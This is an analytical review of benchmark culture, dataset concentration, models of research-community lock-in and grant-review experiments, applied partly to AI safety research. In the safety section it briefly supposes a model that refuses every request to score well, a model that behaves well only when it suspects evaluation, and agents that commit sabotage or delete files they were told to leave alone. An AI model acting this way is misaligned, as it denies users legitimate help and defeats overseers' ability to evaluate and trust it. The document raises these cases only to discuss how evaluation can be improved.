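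Neural networks pulled ahead of other methods in 2012, when AlexNet won the ImageNet contest by more than ten percentage points. Koch and Peterson searched their 90,000 papers for keywords related to five approaches to estimate how many papers on each appeared over time. The number of deep learning papers rose sharply in 2013, while research on the other methods stayed roughly level.

The paper describes this as rival methods fading away and says that deep learning grew at their expense. A footnote explains that the paper counts a constant number of papers as a decline because the field as a whole grows exponentially. The rival methods therefore lost share, but their output held roughly steady. This is good evidence that deep learning became dominant, but not that people stopped working on the alternatives. The data end in 2018, so they can't show what happened once language models took off.

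A later version of the paper, *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, explains this dominance as a symbiosis between large neural networks and benchmark scores. Large neural networks get the highest scores, so researchers who want high scores adopt them. Because nobody can fully explain how these networks work, they are harder to judge by theory or elegance, so the field relies even more on scores. Companies strengthen the cycle because they can buy more data and hardware. A scientist at Apple told Koch and Peterson that adding more of both was "the path of least resistance" because it guaranteed some improvement, unlike trying for an intellectual breakthrough.

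The mechanism is plausible, but interviews can't separate it from the simpler explanation that deep learning worked better. If one method is much better than the others at recognising speech, translating text and labelling images, most researchers will switch to it even without a public leaderboard.

### Concentration on a few datasets

If everyone uses the same few benchmarks, the flaws of those benchmarks affect the whole field. In *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (2021), Koch, Denton and colleagues measured how unevenly researchers use datasets. They took their data from Papers With Code, a website that linked machine-learning papers to the datasets they used. They grouped the papers into 133 task communities, such as face recognition or sentiment analysis. The main analysis covers 2,063 datasets and 26,691 papers.

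Their measure is the Gini coefficient, which economists use for income inequality. If a community uses n datasets, and xᵢ is the number of times it uses dataset i, then

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n²x̄)

where x̄ is the average number of uses per dataset. In words, it is the average gap between two datasets, divided by twice the average use. The team multiplied the result by n/(n − 1) to correct for small samples. The corrected coefficient is 0 if researchers use all datasets equally and 1 if they use only one. Suppose a community uses four datasets 70, 10, 10 and 10 times. The gaps add up to 360, so G = 360 / (2 × 16 × 25) = 0.45, and the correction raises this to 0.60.

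In 2020, the median community had a Gini coefficient of 0.60 for dataset use. The team estimated that the coefficient rose by 0.113 between 2015 and 2020, after adjusting for each community's size and age. The increase was smaller in language processing, where researchers also made more of their own datasets. In the median language community, 27% of papers used datasets made for another task, compared with 72% in computer vision.

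Koch and colleagues interpret the rise as concentration on fewer and fewer datasets, but a Gini coefficient can rise without anyone abandoning a dataset. If a community uses two datasets 50 times each, its coefficient is 0. Adding two new datasets that are each used once raises the corrected coefficient to 0.64. Communities did create many datasets that hardly anyone used, so some of the increase may come from failed attempts to diversify. The team reports largely the same trend with other measures, so these attempts probably don't explain all of it.

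Twelve institutions introduced the datasets that account for more than half of all dataset uses. Bernard Koch explains in AIhub's *The life of a dataset in machine learning research* (2022) that most of these institutions owe their position to one or two popular datasets, and he calls this a subtle way for elite institutions to shape the questions that researchers ask. Koch stresses that the study measured the risk of harm from concentration, not whether harm had occurred.

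Leading companies now share fewer benchmarks than these results might suggest. In *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) collected the benchmarks that 11 developers highlighted when they announced 139 models in 2025. Of the 231 benchmarks, 63.2% appeared in only one developer's announcements. People in industry made up 43.9% of authors across all the benchmarks and 49.3% across those published in 2025.

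These are advertisements, so a company has an obvious reason to pick tests on which its model does well. Researchers may still rely on a few common datasets in their papers, but the variety of benchmarks among developers makes it harder to argue that a handful of tests now steers the whole field. The benchmarks do still reward the same kind of achievement. Among the 15 most popular, tests that include mathematics accounted for 41.7% of highlights.

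### How researchers fared when the field changed course

If deep learning's success changed what the field rewarded, researchers who kept to their old subjects and methods should have lost influence. In *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science*, Bao, Lu and Li (2026) followed 5,359 researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences, between 2003 and 2012. For each year up to 2022, they used a language model to score, from 0 to 1, how similar each researcher's new papers were to their earlier ones. They then compared different years of the same researcher's career, controlling for collaborators and previous success.

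After 2013, a 0.1 increase in similarity was associated with a fall of 1.77 percentile points in citation rank and about 0.28 more papers a year. The citation penalty was close to zero until 2015 and then grew. Part of it came from working on topics that were going out of fashion, but about 80% remained when Bao and colleagues compared papers only with others on the same topic from the same year.

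This penalty is modest, and the evidence for it is not entirely conclusive. When the team matched 926 pairs of similar researchers, the persistent ones ranked only about one percentile point lower, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The measure also doesn't separate deep learning from its rivals, because someone who had worked on neural networks continuously since 2005 would count as persistent. Researchers whose early work was close to deep learning changed slightly less than others, so the penalty for staying with a rival method may have been larger than the average.

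The main comparison leaves out work researchers published elsewhere after they stopped publishing at these conferences. Those who left tended to be junior and less productive, not unusually persistent, so their absence probably doesn't explain the result. In every year after 2013, their earlier papers also drew fewer citations than those of researchers who stayed. But the comparison can't show whether changing direction helped the later work of those who left.

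The effect of persistence on output is at least as relevant to lock-in. Researchers published fewer papers when they changed direction, and the most productive ones changed least. A researcher who leaves deep learning today would presumably also publish less, but would not be joining a fast-growing field where others were ready to cite the new work.

### The case for benchmarks

Benchmarks let anyone compare two results by their scores on the same test, even when only a few specialists can evaluate the papers in detail. One institution can pay to build a dataset and thousands of others can use it, including those who could never afford to build their own. Researchers can also build on a result within weeks instead of waiting for reviewers or for agreement on a theory.

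Shared benchmarks can also protect unpopular ideas. BBN's model beat the approach that theorists preferred, and AlexNet won when many researchers had given up on neural networks. A sceptical panel can reject a proposal because it sounds unpromising, but it is harder to dismiss a method that gets the best score on data the researcher never saw.

The field's largest gains came after it adopted benchmarks. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* accepts the ethical criticisms, including that benchmarks perpetuate social biases and give large companies an advantage, but calls their success in driving progress undeniable. Similarly, biologists held a contest every two years to predict the shapes of proteins, and Google DeepMind entered twice before its AlphaFold program effectively solved the task. Computing power and data grew over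 the same years, so benchmarks can't explain all of the progress. ImageNet's contribution is easier to establish, because it supplied both the contest and the images AlexNet trained on.

Koch and Peterson quote Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, defending the method. LeCun compared researchers who avoid a method because it lacks a theory to someone who looks for lost keys under a street light instead of where they fell. The same comparison can be used against benchmarks, since researchers who are rewarded for high scores will tend to work on problems where progress can be scored.

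### Whether a single selection rule discards useful ideas

Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, subtitled "There Are Futures That Benchmark-Driven AI Cannot See", make this case with a concept from biology. Exaptation is the reuse of a trait for a purpose other than the one it evolved for. Small bones in the mammalian ear, for example, were once part of the jaw. The argument has four steps:

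1. Some ideas become important for a purpose that nobody foresaw.
2. They can do so only if somebody keeps working on them until then.
3. When one rule decides which work gets published and funded, ideas that score badly under it lose their support.
4. A field with a single rule will therefore lose some of the ideas it later needs.

The first two steps are hard to deny. The third is where the examples have to do their work, and they mostly fail to support it:

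| Idea | Early history | How it succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | Roots in control theory (1960) and a Finnish thesis on rounding errors (1970) | A 1986 paper popularised it for neural networks |
| Neural networks | Lost ground to support vector machines around 2000 | Won the ImageNet contest in 2012 |
| Neural machine translation | An early version appeared in 1997, while statistical methods dominated | Won benchmarks once data and computing power had grown |
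| LSTM, a neural network with a memory for sequences | Gathered citations slowly after 1997 | Powered voice assistants |
| Generative adversarial networks, which learn to make realistic images | The 2014 paper did not claim better images than its rivals | A leading conference accepted it, and it became one of the most cited papers in the field |
| Attention, which lets a network weigh different parts of its input | Came from research on translation | Became central to the transformer and then to AlphaFold 2 |

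Backpropagation became popular a year before DARPA's first speech contest, so benchmarks can't have held it back. The conference accepted the paper on generative adversarial networks even though a reviewer doubted it was strong enough. Neural networks and neural translation lost support under benchmarks, but benchmarks also restored it, as Lotfi and colleagues acknowledge for translation. In both cases, the lack of hardware and data would have caused much of the delay however the field judged research. Neural networks had their worst years after *Perceptrons*, when the field had no common benchmarks and judged ideas largely by reputation.

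The LSTM is the best example for critics of benchmarks. It was sound work that was largely overlooked for years because the field was pursuing something else. Its inventors could still publish it, though, and anyone could pick it up later. The attention mechanism is evidence against the critics, because translation and protein prediction, where it was used, both had their own benchmarks. AI gained from having several communities with different tests, which supports the call for multiple standards more than it supports the complaint about benchmarks.

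Lotfi and colleagues concede that all their examples eventually succeeded, and that nobody can observe the ideas that were lost. They compare the situation to conservation, where people protect species without knowing which will prove essential. They also argue that supporting diversity needlessly would waste some effort, while neglecting it could mean discarding what the field most needs. This is a reasonable case for some diversity, but it doesn't establish how much. Supporting weak ideas also takes researchers and money away from stronger ones, and in safety research a delay could do harm too.

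They cite Hao and colleagues' study of 41 million papers as evidence that benchmarks have narrowed machine learning, but the study excluded computer science, so it supports the claim less than they suggest. A better test would compare subfields that adopted benchmarks at different times, such as speech recognition, which had them from 1987, and computer vision, which got them later. If judging all methods by the same benchmarks makes researchers abandon ideas, methods that performed poorly should have disappeared faster in speech recognition than in computer vision during the years in between. The sample would have to include every method researchers were using before benchmarks arrived, not just those that later became famous.

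In each example, somebody could keep working on the idea while most researchers pursued other approaches. BBN and Bell Labs developed statistical methods while the academics DARPA favoured worked on symbolic ones. Seppo Linnainmaa, who wrote the Finnish thesis, didn't need the approval of AI researchers because his thesis wasn't about AI.

### Whether safety is harder to score than capability

Lotfi and colleagues think a single rule is more dangerous for AI safety than it was for capability, meaning what a system can do. A photograph either contains a bird or it doesn't, and the rules of Go are fixed before a game starts. But people have to decide together what makes a system safe, interpretable or aligned with human values, and they disagree. For example, some common definitions of fairness contradict one another, so no system can satisfy all of them in ordinary circumstances. Decades of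 use have also given researchers some confidence that capability scores track real progress, but nobody has comparable evidence for safety scores.

Suppose, for example, that a benchmark measures safety by the share of dangerous requests a model refuses. A model that refuses every request would get a perfect score but be useless. Adding a test of harmless requests would fix that problem, but neither test would detect a model that behaves well only when it suspects it is being evaluated. If publication depends on the refusal score, researchers will get better at training refusals and may give little attention to such models.

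But the contrast between safety and capability is too sharp. Many safety questions have definite answers, such as whether a monitor catches sabotage that researchers planted, or whether an agent deletes files it was told to leave alone. Capability, meanwhile, is often vaguely defined. Baack and colleagues found that "general knowledge application" was the second most popular category of benchmark, although its definition was unclear and many of its tests mainly covered science and mathematics. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Study identifies weaknesses in how AI systems are evaluated* similarly notes that medical exams test only a small part of what doctors do.

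Benchmarks differ in how soon someone notices that a score is misleading. If a translation program scores well but translates badly, users quickly find out. But a safety test may be meant to predict behaviour that is rare, or that appears only when a model has an opportunity it never had in testing. The test's flaws could then stay hidden until something goes wrong, while researchers keep improving their scores.

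Researchers have made two opposite proposals for dealing with flawed tests. *Position: Benchmarking Is Broken* calls for a unified benchmarking framework with quality control, which would make results comparable and cheating harder. Lotfi and colleagues would have conferences apply several scoring systems in parallel, such as one that rewards benchmark results and one that rewards novelty, and accept the best papers under each. They would also protect unconventional work for a limited time and then check what came of it. A common test makes sense where researchers agree on what they are measuring, as with planted sabotage. In interpretability they don't agree, so whoever wrote the common test would set the definition.

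## Models of when a research community settles too early

Nobody can rerun the history of AI research to see whether another choice would have worked better. Philosophers and economists have instead built models of research communities in which they can change one condition at a time. These models can't show that AI research has settled too early, but they identify conditions under which researchers who each make a sensible choice do worse as a group than they could have.

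### When some researchers should use the less promising method

Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagines chemists who want to know the structure of an important molecule. They can use X-ray crystallography, or guess and build models. Everyone agrees crystallography is more likely to work, so everyone uses it. If it fails, no one will have tried building models.

To find a better division of labour, Kitcher writes a method's chance of success with n researchers as

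p(n) = p(1 − e^(−kn))

Here p is the chance that the method would succeed with unlimited effort, and k measures how quickly extra people help. Kitcher assumes that at most one of the two methods will succeed, so their chances add up. With N researchers in total, the best number to put on method 1 is

n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2k

Suppose there are 20 researchers, method 1 has a 50% chance of success with unlimited effort, method 2 has a 30% chance, and k is 0.2. The best split puts 11 researchers on method 1 and 9 on method 2, which gives a 70% chance of success, compared with 49% if everyone uses method 1. The twentieth person on method 1 adds only 0.2 percentage points, while the first person on method 2 adds 5.4. But someone working alone would have a 9% chance with method 1 and 5% with method 2, so researchers who ignore what the others are doing will all choose method 1.

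Ambition can correct much of this. If the discoverer wins a prize, and everyone using the successful method is equally likely to be the discoverer, researchers will leave a crowded method for one with fewer people. In the example, they stop moving when 14 use one method and 6 use the other, which gives a 68% chance of success.

The case for splitting depends heavily on k. Some researchers should use method 2 whenever ln(p₁/p₂) is less than kN. With 20 researchers and k at 0.2, method 1 would have to be about 55 times as promising as method 2 before everyone should use it. If k is 0.02, so that each extra person helps much less, a ratio of 1.5 is enough.

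Some methods also produce little until enough people work on them. Kitcher models this with an S-shaped curve, where progress is slow at first, then fast, then slow again. Suppose 100 researchers all use method 1, and each method needs 30 people to reach its full potential. Each researcher has a 0.5% chance of the prize, but anyone who switches alone has a 0.1% chance, so nobody switches. If a laboratory director switches 15 people at once, each of them has a 1% chance. Kitcher concludes that a little autocracy in laboratories can make a field more flexible. But on the same curve, if a field has too few researchers to bring even one method to its full potential, they should all work on the better one. A narrow focus may therefore suit a small safety topic but not a large one.

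### How shared results can end a search too soon

Kitcher's prize-seekers sometimes work on a method they think is inferior. Zollman (2007), in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, asked whether a community could keep both methods alive if everyone used the one they believed in. The model, which comes from the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal, works like this:

1. Doctors know how often an old treatment works, but not whether a new one is slightly better or slightly worse. Each starts with a random belief about this.
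2. Each doctor uses the treatment they think is better and records the results.
3. They see their own results and those of the colleagues they are connected to, and update their beliefs by Bayes' rule.
4. They repeat this until everyone uses the old treatment or everyone is almost certain that the new one is better.

Suppose the new treatment is better, and four researchers put the probability of this at 33%, 49%, 51% and 66%. Only the last two test it. Both happen to get results that are more likely if the treatment is worse (60%) than if it is better (40%). Each result multiplies the odds that the treatment is better by two-thirds, so the most optimistic researcher's odds fall from 1.94 to 0.86, or a probability of 46%. All four now use the old treatment. They learn nothing about the new one by doing so, and therefore never discover their mistake.

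The chance of both results being unlucky is 16%. If the most optimistic researcher had not heard about the other result, their belief would have fallen only to about 56%, and they would have kept testing and might have corrected the error.

Zollman simulated groups of up to about ten people choosing between treatments, with 10,000 runs for each arrangement. Groups arranged in a circle, where people saw only their two neighbours' results, reached the right answer more often than groups where everyone saw everyone's results, but took much longer. Among all possible networks of three to six people, those with fewer links were also more reliable and usually slower. After disappointing results, about four times as many people changed treatment in a highly connected network as in a sparse one.

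In a second version of the model, from 2010, stubborn starting beliefs also helped, because they kept researchers testing an option after a bad result. But when researchers were both stubborn and poorly connected, they never agreed. A community therefore needs transient diversity, which is variety that lasts long enough for researchers to test the options and then ends. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* argues that many ways of improving group decisions work by creating transient diversity. *How should we promote transient diversity in science?* points out that these methods can also do harm by delaying agreement on a successful theory.

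### The effect appears only in hard problems

Zollman suggested that the networks would rank in the same order however much the treatments differed. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) found that the advantage of sparse networks is much more limited. The study varied the success rate of the new treatment, the number of trials per round and the size of the group, with at least 10,000 runs for each combination.

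In the original simulations, the old treatment worked 50% of the time and the new one 50.1%. With ten researchers each running 1,000 trials a round, the circle's advantage fell below two percentage points when the new treatment worked 51% of the time and disappeared at 52.5%. It takes roughly a million trials to tell 50% from 50.1%, but only about 1,600 to tell 50% from 52.5%, so a single round of shared results is nearly enough to settle the easier case.

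Large groups also gain little from seeing fewer of each other's results. At the original success rates, 100 researchers who saw all the results reached the right answer 99.12% of the time, in 20 rounds on average. Researchers connected in a circle always reached it but took 1,977 rounds. Sparse networks help only when the two methods are nearly equal, the group is small and each round produces little data.

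Some safety research may fit that description, since few people work on some of its questions and the behaviour they look for may be rare. But Rosenstock and colleagues point out that, even then, hiding data from researchers who have too little is an odd remedy. It would be better to have some people keep testing both methods, or to require more evidence before anyone gives up on one. They also cite a related model in which some participants only want to win others over to their view. Well-connected groups do better in that model, which matters in a field where companies report on the safety of their own products.

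### Why the next technology gets too little work

Researchers may neglect an alternative even if they judge its prospects correctly. The economist Daron Acemoglu made this argument in *Diversity and Technological Progress* (2011). Kortum (2012) illustrates it with electric cars in *Comment on "Diversity and Technological Progress"*. An inventor who improved electric cars before there was a mass market would earn little at first, and by the time the market arrived, someone else would probably have made a better version and taken the profit. The early improvement could still be valuable to society, because later inventors would build on it.

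Kortum offers a simpler version of the model. Let h be the yearly chance that the alternative replaces the mainstream technology, r the interest rate, λ the overall rate of innovation, and ζ how much easier it is to innovate in the alternative, where people have tried fewer ideas. If the alternative attracts any research at all, the market gives it the share

s = ((ζ − 1)h − r) / (ζλ)

If h is 10%, r is 5%, λ is 0.2 a year and ζ is 2, the share is 0.05 / 0.4, or 12.5%. A planner who cared about the total benefit would put all research into the alternative, to be ready when it took over. This extreme result depends on the assumption that the alternative is easier to improve, an assumption Kortum calls ad hoc. The result also shows that correcting underinvestment in an alternative need not produce diversity. But Acemoglu's original model does favour more diversity than the market provides.

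In both models, researchers avoid a crowded alternative because a competitor will soon overtake them. Kortum suspects that, more commonly, researchers working on an alternative make it more attractive to others. For example, electric cars needed better batteries, and battery researchers learn from one another, so having more of them would have attracted others. This agrees with Kitcher's S-shaped curve and suggests that a few isolated grants for a neglected approach might achieve little.

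For AI safety, the mainstream technology might be the transformer, and the alternative might be a different kind of model. A company has little commercial reason to develop safety methods for a design that nobody sells yet. The argument is weaker for universities, because researchers can keep collecting citations after others improve on their work.

### When two decision-makers share one ranking

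The researchers in these models choose their own projects. When funders or access brokers choose for them, the accuracy and independence of those choices matter too. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, examine this with two firms that each hire one person from the same pool. They make the following assumptions:

- Each candidate would be worth the same to either firm, but neither firm knows the true values.
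- Each firm can use its own ranking or an algorithm's. The firms' own rankings are equally accurate and independent of each other.
- The algorithm is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking.
- The firms choose in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked person still available, who always accepts.

Two further conditions produce the paradox. When two equally accurate rankings disagree about first place, a ranking's first choice must be better on average than its second. The firm that picks second must also do better when the firm that picks first uses a less accurate ranking. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under these conditions, there is always some more accurate algorithm that each firm should adopt whatever the other does, even though both would do better if neither adopted it.

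The same can happen with research proposals. Suppose two funders each support one of three proposals, only one of which is any good. A funder's own panel ranks the good proposal first 60% of the time, second 20% and third 20%. A shared panel ranks it first 70% of the time, second 15% and third 15%. The order of the two bad proposals is random. This table gives a funder's chance of supporting the good proposal:

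| | Other funder uses the shared panel | Other funder uses its own panel |
|---|---|---|
| This funder uses the shared panel | 42.5% | 50.5% |
| This funder uses its own panel | 40.5% | 44% |

Both funders use the shared panel because it is the better choice in both columns. Their combined chance of supporting the good proposal is then 85%, compared with 88% if each had used its own panel. The chance is lower because both funders miss the good proposal when the shared panel ranks it last, whereas with separate panels the second funder can correct the first one's mistake. If the shared panel ranked the good proposal first 80% of the time and last only 10%, the combined chance would be 90%, and sharing would be better than using separate panels.

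*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) shows that if no firm can gain by changing its ranking, the firms together get at least half the value they could get from the best choice among the available rankings, for any number of firms and rankings. (Jon Kleinberg wrote the earlier paper.)

The proof starts with the people the firms would hire under the best combination of rankings. Either earlier firms hire at least half of this group, measured by value, or at least half is still available when each firm's turn comes. In the second case, the firms could expect to get at least that much value by switching rankings. Since no firm can do better by switching, they must already be getting at least as much.

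Kleinberg and colleagues call this reassuring, but the guarantee has two conditions that may not hold for research proposals. First, every ranking must be more likely to put any two candidates in the right order than in the wrong one. If reviewers consistently rate good unconventional work below mediocre familiar work, the loss can be much larger, and with unlimited bias it has no upper limit. Second, the firms must be free to switch rankings. With a single gatekeeper, researchers and funders would have no other ranking, so the guarantee would not apply.

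A single body could still gain some of the benefit of independence. Kleinberg and Raghavan describe a committee that wants to hire two people. Under their first condition, it should hire its top choice, then meet again another day and rank the remaining candidates afresh to choose the second. An access broker could likewise use a new panel for each batch of places instead of continuing down the same list.

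### When everyone gets the same advice

*Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science* (Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin, August 2026) simulates 100 research teams that can ask an AI system for advice. Each team's strategy consists of 20 yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to use a particular method. In the main runs, the value of each decision depends on nine others, so a change that helps one team may hurt another.

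In each round, a team has a 10% chance of looking to its most successful neighbour. Otherwise it asks the AI or tries one change within its own expertise. Teams adopt a change only if it improves their results. The AI gives advice on ten of the 20 decisions and recommends whatever the best-performing team is doing.

This uniform advice reduced the diversity of strategies by 25% on average. It improved the final results when the ten decisions were largely independent of the other ten and teams asked for advice only moderately often. When the two halves depended more on each other, the advice made little difference at best, and heavy use made the results worse. Teams with narrow expertise benefited most. Teams that could explore 15 of the decisions themselves often did better at first but ended up worse off than they would have been without the AI.

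Diversity fell most when the decisions were easiest to separate, which was also when the advice helped most. A loss of diversity alone therefore does not show that a community has settled too early. This part of the model is not specific to AI, so teams that all copied the leading laboratory's methods should behave similarly.

Fazelpour and colleagues tested two remedies. Recommending the methods of a random team from the top tenth helped only when the decisions were easy to separate. Recommending the single best change for each team helped much more widely, and with light use, diversity stayed about as high as without the AI, or slightly higher. But the simulated AI knew each team's whole strategy and the exact result of every possible change, which no real adviser does. The simulated teams could also recognise bad advice immediately, whereas real researchers may take years, so uniform advice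 could be more harmful in practice than in the simulation.

### How much agreement is too much

People who choose independently will agree some of the time, so a claim of monoculture needs a baseline. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, show how much the choice of baseline matters when researchers measure whether AI models give the same answers. A common baseline uses only accuracy. If two models answer correctly with probabilities p₁ and p₂, independent models should both be right or both be wrong with probability

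p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

If two models are each 80% accurate and answer independently, they will both be right or both be wrong on 68% of questions. Suppose instead that both models always get the easy half of the questions right, and each gets 60% of the hard half right. Each is still 80% accurate, but they will agree in this way on 76% of questions, even if they answer the hard ones independently. The extra eight points come from differences in question difficulty, not from any similarity between the models.

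Jo and colleagues reanalysed the answers of 72 language models to 14,042 questions. When they accounted for question difficulty, most of the apparent excess agreement between models disappeared, and in some cases it became slightly negative.

This result doesn't prove that the models are independent, because the team had to estimate difficulty from the same answers. If all the models share a blind spot, the questions in it will look hard. When the team analysed only OpenAI's models, those models appeared to have little in common beyond what difficulty explained. Their similarity became visible after the team added other companies' models. Monoculture is therefore harder to detect the more complete it is. The team also proves that a flexible enough baseline can account for any pattern of agreement. It recommends choosing baselines on theoretical grounds, repeating the analysis with several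 of them, and investigating any differences in the results.

Two review panels may choose the same proposals because those proposals are good, or because the reviewers trained in the same places and share the same prejudices. Adding more panels of the same kind can't show which explanation is right, but adding reviewers from a different background might. Likewise, measured trends in AI topics don't show how many researchers would have chosen the dominant methods if each had judged them independently.

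### What one would need to know about safety research

Kitcher's ideal division of labour is the work of an imaginary monarch with "an unerring eye for detecting the objective merits of theories". Anyone who wants to apply these models to safety research would have to estimate several quantities instead:

| Quantity | Why it matters | How to estimate it |
|---|---|---|
| How much each extra researcher improves an approach's chances, and whether it needs a critical mass | Determines whether to split a field or concentrate it | Track progress on past safety topics as people joined |
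| How much data it takes to tell two approaches apart | Early agreement is riskier when this is large | Repeat the same comparison and measure how much the results vary |
| Whether work on the popular approach reveals anything about the neglected one | If it does, researchers can still discover a mistake | Check whether past results on one approach predicted results on another |
| How soon a new AI design might take over, and how much safety work would carry over | Determines how much to invest in alternatives now | Test today's safety methods on models that aren't transformers |
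| How accurate selectors are, and whether they make the same mistakes | Determines whether one ranking is better than several | Have separate panels rank the same proposals, then compare the results |
| The cost of delay | Keeping options open takes time | Mostly a judgement about how fast AI will advance |

The chance that each approach would succeed with unlimited effort, p in Kitcher's formula, is probably the hardest to estimate, but a rough guess may be enough. In the example with 20 researchers, cutting method 2's chance from 30% to 10% only changes the best split from 11 and 9 to 14 and 6. By contrast, a tenfold error in k can change the answer from a nearly even split to assigning all 20 to one method.

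Selectors' accuracy is easier to study because panels already rank proposals. But comparing those rankings shows only how often panels agree. Someone has to carry out some low-ranked proposals to find out how often the panels are right.

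## Experiments on grant reviewers and other gatekeepers

Researchers give up the idea behind a rejected grant proposal in a third to a half of cases, according to an estimate cited in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016). Whoever chooses proposals can therefore change what a field studies. Comparing accepted proposals with rejected ones won't show how gatekeepers do this, because the accepted ones may simply be better. Studies of AI research can't isolate the effect of gatekeepers' choices either, because topics and resources became concentrated over the same years. Researchers in other sciences, mostly medicine, have come closer to isolating it by assigning reviewers at random or by studying events that no gatekeeper planned.

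### How reviewers score familiar and novel ideas

Boudreau and colleagues worked with a US medical school that was offering grants for research on hormone-related disease. The school received 150 proposals, each about six pages long and by a single author. The team recruited 142 of the school's researchers as reviewers, including some who had never worked on the disease, and gave each 15 randomly chosen proposals. Reviewers scored a proposal's likely impact from 1 to 10 without knowing who had written it or what other reviewers thought.

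To measure how close a proposal was to a reviewer's own work, a librarian gave each proposal about 12 keywords from a standard medical list. The team compared these with the keywords on the reviewer's papers. If aᵢ is 1 when the proposal has keyword i and 0 otherwise, and bᵢ is the number of the reviewer's papers with that keyword, then

closeness = Σ aᵢbᵢ / √(Σ aᵢ² × Σ bᵢ²)

If a proposal has the keywords "insulin" and "diet", and a reviewer has written three papers on insulin and four on bone, the closeness between them is 3 / √(2 × 25), or about 0.42. It would be 0 for a reviewer who had written only about bone.

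Reviewers whose own work was furthest from a proposal scored it about 0.9 points higher than those whose work was closest, after the team adjusted for each proposal's average score and each reviewer's general severity. Reviewers were assigned to proposals at random, so this is good evidence that expertise itself made them harsher, probably because experts notice more flaws. Self-interest fits the data less well, because reviewers were not especially hard on proposals that were both novel and close to their own work, which would have been the most threatening competition.

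The team measured a proposal's novelty by how many pairs of its keywords had never appeared together in the medical literature. In a linear model, the most novel proposals scored 2.67 points lower than the least novel. But a little novelty raised scores, and the most novel fifth of proposals accounted for most of the penalty.

This result is weaker than the one on expertise, because novelty can't be assigned to proposals at random. Boudreau and colleagues instead adjusted for topic, length, the author's publication record and other features, which they knew only for proposals from inside the school. That left 689 scores, or about 49 proposals if each had the usual 14 reviewers. They argue that these adjustments leave little out, because the adjustments explain the scores nearly as well as a separate adjustment for every proposal would. But the adjustments include individual keywords, and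 with so few proposals a regression could fit the scores closely without capturing quality. They also accept that highly novel proposals may really have been worse on average.

The finding on expertise probably applies to model access, because an access broker would also ask specialists to predict the results of work that nobody has done. It matters most when different proposals go to different kinds of reviewers. Specialists would probably review a proposal on a popular safety method and find its flaws, while outsiders might review an equally good proposal on an obscure method and score it almost a point higher. This would accidentally favor the obscure method, but a penalty for novelty would work against it, and nobody knows which effect would be larger for AI proposals.

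Hiding authors' names may also matter. Boudreau and colleagues contrast their result with Danielle Li's study of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US public funder of medical research. Li found that proposals were more likely to win a grant if they cited members of the committee that judged them. Those committees knew the applicants' names and discussed the proposals openly. AI safety is a small field, and its reviewers would often recognise an author's work without a name, so Li's result may be the better guide to how they judge proposals.

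### When reviewers see one another's scores

Panels often discuss proposals before they decide. *Conservatism Gets Funded?* (Lane, Teplitskiy and colleagues, 2021) tested one part of this process in two medical grant competitions, with 369 reviewers and 97 proposals in total. Each reviewer scored a proposal alone, then saw a range of scores, such as 2–5, that the researchers had invented but attributed to other experts. Reviewers could then change their own scores.

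Reviewers who saw lower scores cut their own by 0.76 points on average, on scales that ran to 8 or 9, while those who saw higher scores raised theirs by only 0.45 points. Both changes are relative to reviewers who saw scores similar to their own. The team calls this asymmetry a negativity bias.

This comparison isn't entirely fair, because the team couldn't show higher scores to reviewers who had already given nearly full marks. It partly compares cuts by generous reviewers with rises by harsh ones. The team therefore repeated the analysis for scores in the middle of the range, where reviewers could have seen either:

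| Reviews included | Cut after seeing lower scores | Rise after seeing higher scores |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| Middle scores only | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| Middle scores, adjusted for the original score | 0.66 | 0.50 |
| Middle scores, comparing each reviewer's own changes | 0.91 | 0.51 |

The two numbers in the second row are too close to tell apart. Some negativity bias seems likely, but it could be slight or large, and its size can decide which proposal wins. Suppose three reviewers give a divisive proposal 8, 8 and 2, averaging 6.0, and a safer one 6, 6 and 5, averaging 5.67. They then see each other's scores and adjust their scores for the divisive proposal. If they adjust by the amounts in the first row, its average falls to 5.64 and it loses. If they adjust by the amounts in the second row, its average falls only to 5.77 and it still wins.

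In 160 reviews, the invented scores happened to match the other reviewers' actual opinions. Reviewers lowered their scores in 25% of these cases and raised them in 9%. The revised rankings would have replaced four of the top ten proposals in one competition and two of the top five in the other. Lane and colleagues conclude that sharing scores favours proposals with few weaknesses over those with the best balance of strengths and weaknesses. But they did not measure how risky the proposals were or follow the research afterwards, so the replacements could have been just as risky, or better.

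Averaging reviewers' scores may hurt novel ideas even if the reviewers never see each other's scores. Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader (2023), in *Choose Your Moments*, argue that novel ideas are less likely to get consistently high ratings, so a funder that averages scores will tend to reject them. If so, a broker could reserve some places for proposals that divide its reviewers. But Boudreau and colleagues found no sign that reviewers disagreed more about novel proposals. The reviewers just gave those proposals lower scores, in which case reserving places for divisive ones wouldn't help much.

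The negativity bias should also appear in any panel whose members share scores, although real reviewers also exchange arguments, which may correct mistakes. When the proposal is for model access rather than a grant, a reviewer who rates it poorly may have noticed that it could leak a model's secrets or help someone misuse it, and the other reviewers should then give that opinion extra weight. A broker could let one reviewer block a proposal over security but not over its scientific merit.

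### Partial lotteries

Reviewers in the Boudreau experiment agreed so little that differences between proposals explained only 26% of the variation in scores. When the team ranked proposals by their closest expert's score instead of the average score, the proposals moved by an average of 32 places. Shuffling 150 proposals at random would move them by an average of about 50 places. Any one person's score is erratic, which explains some of the movement, but the result still suggests that luck often decides which proposals land just above the cut-off.

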